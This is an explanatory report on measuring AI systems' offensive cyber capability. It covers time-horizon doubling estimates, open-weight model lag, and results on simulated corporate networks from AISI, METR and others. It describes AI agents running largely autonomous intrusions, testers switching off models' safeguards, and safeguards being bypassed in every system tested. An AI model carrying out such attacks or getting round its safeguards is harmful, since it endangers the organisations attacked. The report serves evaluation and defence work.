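# AI cyberattack capability: how fast it is rising, and whether public fear follows the threat

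## Background: how cyberattacks work and where AI comes in

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, steal from, disrupt or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Until recently, people did the thinking and used ordinary software to speed up the repetitive parts. AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that thinking. They can look for weak points, write attack code, run it, and use the result to decide what to try next. "AI cyberattack capability" means how much of an attack such a system can carry out. Researchers measure this capability in tests, and attackers use some of it. Each new incident revives public fear, but how capable the systems are is a separate question from whether that fear rises and falls with the actual danger.

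### The stages of an intrusion

A hypothetical tile wholesaler with forty employees has a website, an accounts server, a few dozen laptops and a gateway, the machine that staff use to log in from home.

The attacker begins by looking for a way in. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide for ordinary organisations from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguishes targeted attacks, which may take months of groundwork against one chosen victim, from un-targeted ones, in which the attacker tries as many machines as possible and breaks into any that are vulnerable. The attack on our wholesaler is un-targeted. A scan of the internet finds its gateway, which runs software two years out of date. The attacker gets in through a known weakness in that software, but at first has only the limited rights of an ordinary program. The attacker then finds an administrator's password in a forgotten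 file on the gateway. With an administrator's rights, the attacker moves across the network to the accounts server and copies the customer records. In the last step, known as ransomware, the attacker scrambles the originals and leaves a note demanding money.

Specialists divide this sequence in different ways. The NCSC guide has four stages: survey, delivery (getting within reach of a weakness), breach, and "affect", which covers everything the attacker does once inside. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists fifteen goals, including reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation (gaining higher rights), lateral movement (going from machine to machine), exfiltration (stealing data) and impact (damage). The longer list helps in interpreting test results, because an AI system may do well at reconnaissance and badly at lateral movement. The steps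 in either list need not follow a fixed order, and a persistent attacker repeats them many times.

To complete an attack, an AI system has to get through a chain of steps. Suppose there are ten steps, the system gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ends the attempt. The system then completes about 35% of its attempts (0.9 to the tenth power). If its reliability per step rises to 99%, it completes about 90%. Real attacks can be easier than this, because an attacker can often retry a failed step, or harder, because a clumsy step may alert the defenders. Still, a fairly small gain in reliability per step can look like a sudden leap in the success of whole attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, attributed the limits of AI attackers at that time to this kind of failure: systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track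 of what they had already done, and could not recover from simple errors without a person's help.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. The NCSC guide lists three sources: mistakes in the code, features that work as intended but that attackers can misuse, and errors by users and administrators. The wholesaler's gateway has a coding mistake, and its file with the password is a human error. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit for it are different skills, which AI tests often score separately.

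A patch is the software maker's fix for a vulnerability. If no patch exists when someone finds or uses the vulnerability, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The American standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *zero day attack*, uses a slightly different test, that the flaw was previously unknown. A maker can know about a flaw for weeks before it has a patch. Zero-days used to be expensive. In 2016 the NCSC put their market price at up to hundreds of thousands of pounds and associated them with the best-resourced attackers. Once a zero-day becomes public, others build reusable attacks from it, which may be free to download within days.

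Most attackers never need one. The maker of the wholesaler's gateway released a patch two years ago, but nobody installed it, perhaps because doing so meant an evening without remote access and might have broken the ordering system. Unpatched systems are common well beyond small firms. Even state-sponsored hackers often get in through flaws that already have patches, according to the NCSC's annual report of November 2026, which Martin (2026) covered in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Groups linked to governments have used AI to analyse newly disclosed vulnerabilities, so each announcement starts a race between the people installing the fix and the people writing the exploit.

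### Models, agents and harnesses

A model is a trained AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act in a loop, in which the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A chatbot could tell an attacker what an error message from the wholesaler's gateway means, while an agent can read the message, change its approach and try again, several hundred times if necessary.

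A model's harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness can matter nearly as much as the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared frontier models in a minimal harness with the best agents built by outside developers, using a standard set of programming tasks. In late 2024, the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not determine why.

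Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and developers charge by the token. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on one task, so it is a rough measure of effort and cost. A larger budget allows more attempts and longer searches. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 figure from the NCSC that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a large company costs about £65. The best public models completed more than half of the steps at that cost, but none completed them all. A test score therefore depends on the harness and budget as well as the model, and a low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or stopped it early.

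Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own computers, so they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model. Its developer can build in refusals, but users can remove them, and nobody sees what those users do with the model. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, based on data up to October 2025. If that lag persists, safeguards on closed models will delay wide access to a dangerous ability by months rather than years.

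### Three degrees of involvement

"AI-powered attack" may mean almost anything, so it helps to go back to the tile wholesaler and ask who does the work.

In an assisted attack, a person carries out the attack with help from AI. The attacker might ask a chatbot to write a convincing email in the name of an Italian tile supplier or help fix a script that will not run, but still types every command and makes every decision. In a semi-autonomous attack, AI does parts of the job itself. The attacker picks the wholesaler and starts an agent, which scans the gateway, gets in and reports back. A person then approves the move to the accounts server and sets the ransom. In an autonomous attack, AI carries out every step. The attacker, who has never heard of the wholesaler, supplies a list of ten thousand companies, and by morning the agent has stolen the wholesaler's customer records without further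 input.

The number of assisted attacks depends on how many hours skilled criminals can work, but as attacks become autonomous, it depends mostly on how many tokens the criminals can pay for. At prices like £65 an attempt, it may be worth using an agent to attack firms too small to justify an evening of a criminal's time.

The borders between degrees of automation are blurry, and people draw them to suit themselves. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapted the six levels of automated driving to security tools. At level 2, the AI suggests actions and a person carries them out. At levels 3 and 4, the AI can run complete attack sequences, but people handle unusual cases and check the results. At level 5, the AI would do every security task in all conditions without a human, which Mayoral-Vilches thought might stay theoretical. By this standard, a system is not fully autonomous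 if a person can veto it at any point. One of the paper's examples is XBOW, a company that advertised a "fully autonomous" AI penetration tester (a tool that attacks systems with permission, to find their weaknesses) while its staff reviewed the findings before submission.

The complaint about marketing is fair, but level 5 is too demanding a standard for judging attackers. It requires a system to repair weaknesses as well as exploit them, and to handle any network, but criminals don't need either ability. If software breaks into only one in fifty poorly maintained networks without human help, it has still carried out an autonomous attack on that network.

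Some headlines also contradict each other because autonomy can be measured in different ways. In a campaign disclosed in November 2025, AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work while people stepped in at a few decision points. The campaign was close to autonomous in terms of effort but semi-autonomous in terms of control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classed it as semi-autonomous. The report added that, as of February, nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack in the real world. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the following summer.

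### From phishing text to running intrusions

AI's role in cyberattacks changed over about three years. In 2023 and 2024, discussion focused mostly on phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and help with code. In an early assessment looking ahead to 2025, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with reconnaissance and deceiving people. Woodward and Rogoyski describe documented misuse before 2025 as mostly assistive, with AI used for better lures, faster malware writing, translation and research on targets. Over the same period, the length of security task that models could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months in AISI's tests, and in late 2025 the first largely AI-run espionage campaign became public. By November 2026 the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing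 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had encountered attackers using ready-made agent software, originally written for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little, but for now they are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect.

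### Capability, use, harm and concern

News reports often confuse four quantities. Capability is what an AI system can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Use is how much attackers rely on AI. Harm is what victims lose. Concern is how worried the public or specialists say or show they are. A further term, the threat level, means how likely and how damaging real attacks are in a given period. Attacks add to the threat level whether or not they involve AI.

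AI's capability for cyberattacks can grow while its use in them does not, because safeguards restrict the most capable models. Testers often switch those safeguards off to find the upper limit of what a model can do, so their results describe capabilities that ordinary customers cannot readily get. Access can also be withdrawn suddenly, as in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, though their capabilities had not changed. However, AISI found ways round the safeguards in every system it tested.

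Cyberattacks can do harm without AI. The attack in the tile wholesaler's story would have worked without it, since an old flaw and a stray password were enough. The NCSC similarly observed that the AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026 exploited no new weaknesses. National figures also suggest that harm is only loosely tied to AI capability. In DSIT's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, an official British survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The share was again 43% in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, though AI had become much more capable in the meantime. This is weak evidence that harm held steady, because the survey misses attacks that organisations never noticed or would not report, and the headline share counts trivial and ruinous incidents equally.

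Defenders can use the same models, which is another reason why more capability need not mean more harm. They can search their own software for flaws before an attacker does, sift alerts, and automate part of the response. Who gains more is disputed, even within the NCSC. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely. An exploit either works or does not, which gives an automated system the clear signal it needs, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such signal, and a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down the wholesaler's gateway causes the kind of disruption an attacker might seek. The NCSC's annual report, published six weeks later, said that defenders still have the structural advantage because they own the network and can change it. Both can be right if Chismon is describing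 the next year or two and the annual report the longer run, though the wholesaler would still face the near-term disadvantage.

Use is the hardest of the four to observe, because a victim who finds scrambled files usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent scrambled them. Official statements from late 2026 show the difficulty. On 22 September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it said began in September. The statements cover slightly different things, so they need not conflict, but they suggest that reports of attackers' activity can lag by a couple of months.

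Public concern can change without an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers have to raise enormous sums, and argue that their publicity mixes modest product improvements with alarming announcements about how dangerous the products might be. This is a good reason to discount how companies describe their products, but a weak reason to discount the trend in capability, which government testers with nothing to sell have measured themselves. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC was responding to a laboratory result in which two models solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built.

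## Timed tasks: how fast the attacks AI can carry out are getting longer

One way to measure AI's cyberattack capability is by the length of the tasks it can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. Researchers call this length the model's time horizon. They plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. Recent estimates of this doubling time for security tasks range from just under five months to eight. The strongest models of spring 2026 exceeded both of the trend lines AISI had drawn.

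### From stopwatch to doubling time

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the method for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Security researchers have since adopted it.

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It collects self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check, and pays professionals to do them as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Like new hires, the professionals don't know the system they are working on, so they probably take longer than someone who does.

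Next, the testers run a model on the same tasks. METR gives the model six attempts at each, within a limit on time and tokens, and people review suspicious runs for cheating.

The testers then fit a curve that relates success to task length. Suppose a task takes people a time t, and the model has a 50% horizon of h. Its chance of success, p, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is shorter:

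t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 would have an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. It would finish four-hour tasks about 20% of the time and 16-hour tasks about 6% of the time. A 6% success rate would be useless to a company buying a coding assistant, but it might be enough for a criminal with a list of ten thousand companies to attack. The 80% horizons that AISI now publishes are therefore a conservative guide to what attackers could do with a model.

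The last step turns horizons into a rate. If H₀ is the horizon of the best models at some starting date and D is the doubling time in months, the horizon m months later is

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so ordinary line-fitting gives D. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper that uses METR's data, describes fitting a line to the logarithm of the horizons against release date, then resampling the models 10,000 times to see how much the line moves. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola on the unlogged horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better. That is a reason to use the curve to describe the past, but AISI, which fits the same kind of curve, warns that it is neither a forecast nor a law.

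A two-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who keeps retrying therefore gains less than the percentage suggests, because some failures will recur however often the agent tries.

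### AISI's estimates

AISI applies the method to its "narrow cyber suite", a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The skills tested include web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each task is like one step in the attack on the tile wholesaler, such as getting through the gateway, and does not include moving from there to the accounts server.

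AISI's first published estimate was that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months. Models could finish tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and of more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI called the estimate an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, at first only to selected users, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows both models well above the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI does not know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

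These figures cover different periods, so the difference between them does not necessarily mean that progress sped up between November 2025 and February 2026. The earlier fit includes the slower years 2023 and 2024, and the later one leaves most of them out. A single acceleration in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, could account for much of the difference.

The 4.7-month figure comes from tests in which AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in its simulated networks. AISI uses the lower limit because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. In separate work, AISI found that raising the limit increases horizon estimates. Recent models gain most from a higher limit, so the cap probably also makes growth look slower than it is.

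The human times are a weaker point, because AISI has timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have made timed attempts at those.

Some errors in the human times would not change the doubling time. For example, if the experts overestimated every task's time by 50%, every horizon would simply be 50% too long. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's software data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

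An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend. If AISI's experts estimated short tasks correctly but gave twice the true length for long ones, the newest model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. About 16 months passed between the first reasoning models and the February estimate, enough for 3.4 doublings at 4.7 months each. If the error produced one of those doublings, the true doubling time would be between six and seven months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this kind of error in METR's data either, since METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

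The trend also rests on few models. When AISI recalculated it with any one of them left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which corresponds to growth of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year. That is reasonably stable for so few models, but the check would not reveal a problem with the tasks, since every model faced the same ones.

### Other groups' estimates

An independent researcher tried the method on security tasks before AISI published. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) describes the June 2025 result, which drew on five sets of tasks. The doubling time was about five months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. In AISI's tests at about the same date, the horizon was over an hour. The models were much the same, so the tenfold difference must come mostly from the tasks, the human completion times and the set-up, such as the June study's limit of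 one attempt per model. A statement such as "AI can now do one-hour hacks" therefore means little without the name of the test, but the doubling times from different groups are at least roughly comparable.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and just over three hours for the best models of early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The two models' horizons were above both of Lyptus's trend lines, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*.

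Lyptus also measured the effect of a larger token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, an increase of 1.8 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, paying for five times as many tokens raised the horizon about as much as ten months of progress in the models, so an attacker with money can in effect use next year's model. An estimate made at a fixed low budget leaves out this gain.

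METR's figures are for software tasks, with a minority from cybersecurity. They matter here because writing and fixing code is a large part of hacking, and because METR has more data. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The same post predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, had taken up a sizable share of spending on computing.

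By November 2026 no slowdown had appeared. METR published new results that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The same models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Much of hacking has a clear test of success, so this weakness may hold back an AI attacker less than it would an AI manager.

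| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR, calculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
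| METR, via Faisal | Software | To November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The last column is calculated as 2^(12/D), where D is the doubling time in months. The doubling time depends more on the starting date of the fit than on who ran the tests. Fits that start before 2024 give doubling times of eight months or more, and fits that start in 2024 or later give less than six.

### An example: from 16 minutes to eight hours

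AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. At eight months per doubling, reaching it would take more than three years. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take about 23 months, until August 2027.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under the same token cap, the model solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. It appears to have arrived about 16 months early.

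This exaggerates the jump, because the trend describes the best model at each date, and AISI classed Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier. For Mythos Preview to have arrived on schedule, the best model of September 2025 would have needed an 80% horizon of about three hours. AISI's figure for mid-2025 was "over an hour" at 50% success, which is an easier standard. So the frontier was probably well short of three hours that September, and Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, though by less than 16 months. AISI's published results also come from a slightly later version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the one it first tested, showing that capability can rise between releases too.

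### When models reach the top of the test

Mythos Preview's results are impressive, but they don't establish its horizon. Testers can't estimate a horizon without seeing where a model starts to fail. The longest task in AISI's suite takes people 12 hours. If a model solves every task, the fitted curve has no downward slope, and a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200.

A test on which models solve every task cannot measure how fast the horizon is growing either. If one model has a true horizon of 20 hours and its successor has one of 80 hours, the horizon has doubled twice. But both models get the same perfect score, so progress appears to have stopped.

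Six tasks is also a very small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all security tasks of that length would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. And long tasks are not always the hardest. When AISI sorted its tasks by the skill they require, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level ones. No model could complete any of these before April 2025, so 73% is a big advance, but it leaves more room for improvement than the results for the longest tasks do.

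METR ran into the same problem with software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the pace METR has measured. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

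Researchers who fit trends to METR's data may leave out models with time horizons above 16 hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does. This reduces noise but removes the newest and strongest models, so the fit would be slow to show an acceleration.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons double about every four months, even that test would be useful for only a few model releases. METR's November update did include much longer tasks, which allowed it to give a figure for GPT-6 Astra.

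For cyberattacks, testers have turned to a different kind of test. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, argued that capabilities had outgrown the simpler settings and that tests now needed active opponents. AISI has built harder simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the hardest network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. This is good evidence that cyber capability kept rising after the spring, but it can't be converted into a doubling time, because the results don't show how many doublings separate a model that always solves a network from one that never does.

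### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting access to a closed model works only until an open-weight model of the same ability comes out, so it matters how far the open models lag behind.

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for two Chinese models as of July 2026. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

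AISI put the open models' overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months is near the middle of the newer range. AISI trusts its short-task results more than its network results, because it has many short tasks and few networks. It is unclear why the lag was longer on the network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to stay on track during a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

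The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone attacking many small firms may care more about the price difference than about a few months' difference in skill.

In July 2026 it was unclear whether open-weight developers could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The first test came that month, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. AISI assessed the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to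 Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash, so Kimi K3's score of 32% does not mean it could exploit a third of the flaws. Attackers most want arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, and the strongest models averaged 20.

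On the simulated company network, the gap was smaller. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. No AI model had finished that network before April, and three months later an open-weight model could occasionally do it.

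UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and its overall estimate for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, as testers often do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a lot of further training, so the company did not have to build a new model from scratch.

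The extra training made Kimi K3.1 Pro far better at hacking, which Moonshot tried to limit by removing cyberattack material from the training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, presumably because much of the skill comes from being good at code in general, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

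Users of an open-weight model can remove a built-in refusal more easily than they can make up for material left out of its training. They have to teach the model the missing skill, which takes data, expertise and, for a model with nearly three trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a lot of computing power. This is an obstacle, but not a decisive one when the model already scores 81%.

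In December, AISI published its own tests in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), comparing the model with a closed one that Anthropic had released in June. It used three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to show that either model is better, and could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. Neither model finished Zero Energy, the hardest network.

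Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no tasks. AISI tested it as released, but had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards to get comparable results. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a lag of four months, and published its files for anyone to download in November, a lag of five. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. The models attackers can download have still improved enormously, because the frontier models they trail are improving fast.

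### How long a restriction buys

If the lag stays at four to seven months, defenders with access to the best closed models have about that long to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. AISI calls this period preparation time.

If horizons double every 4.7 months, a frontier model's horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of a model four to seven months behind. A government could preserve a lead of roughly that size by restricting each new frontier model, for as long as the lag lasted, but any particular ability would still spread eventually.

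The head start can be shorter than the open-weight lag because other companies also build closed models and may grant access more freely. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview partly so that defenders could get ahead, but within weeks AISI found GPT-5.5 nearly as good. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated company network in two out of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview at the time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Attackers can also avoid waiting for an open model by buying illegally resold access to a closed one.

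However, AISI counts from a closed model's public release. If a developer shares the model privately with defenders for two months before that, they get two extra months to prepare. Running the largest open models also takes a rack of specialised chips or a rented copy, which deters some amateurs but not organised groups.

In five months, a large software company can search its code with a frontier model and send out patches. That time helps the tile wholesaler much less, because it had already gone two years without patching its gateway.

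## Simulated networks: whole attacks, and what tests leave out

The timed tasks each test one step of an attack, while a cyber range tests the whole sequence in a simulated network, where an AI agent has to find its own way from one machine to the next. In April 2026, the best models could occasionally finish AISI's simulated corporate network. By December, OpenAI's newest models were solving its hardest range in every completed run. These results are good evidence that AI can take over small, poorly protected networks, but weaker evidence about defended ones. They also don't show how much an unskilled person could do with the same models.

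### From puzzles to networks

Many early tests of AI hacking used capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from security competitions. The setter hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a small system, and anyone who produces the flag must have broken in. A computer can check the answer, so these challenges are easy to score and repeat.

Capture-the-flag challenges have become almost too easy for models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in success rates from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench, a standard set of these challenges, at the first attempt. But the challenges leave out much of an attacker's work, because the setter has already chosen the target, guaranteed that it has a weakness, and defined success. In the attack on the tile wholesaler, the attacker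 had to find out that a forgotten file on the gateway mattered, and that the password in it would open the accounts server.

AISI built two ranges to test this kind of work. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, and the ordinary IT around it.

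The agent starts inside the network, with a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in AISI's timed tasks. Because a model cannot read that much text at once, the harness condenses the record of earlier work as the attempt goes on, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data.

### Results on the undefended ranges

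In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the model's average as 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18.

AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. In July, Anthropic included AISI's findings on Claude Opus 5 in that model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

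| Model | Results published | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview might therefore be equally good at The Last Ones, although the newer one's three completions of Cooling Tower suggest a real improvement. The change from no completions by any model before April to eight in ten by July is much too large to be luck.

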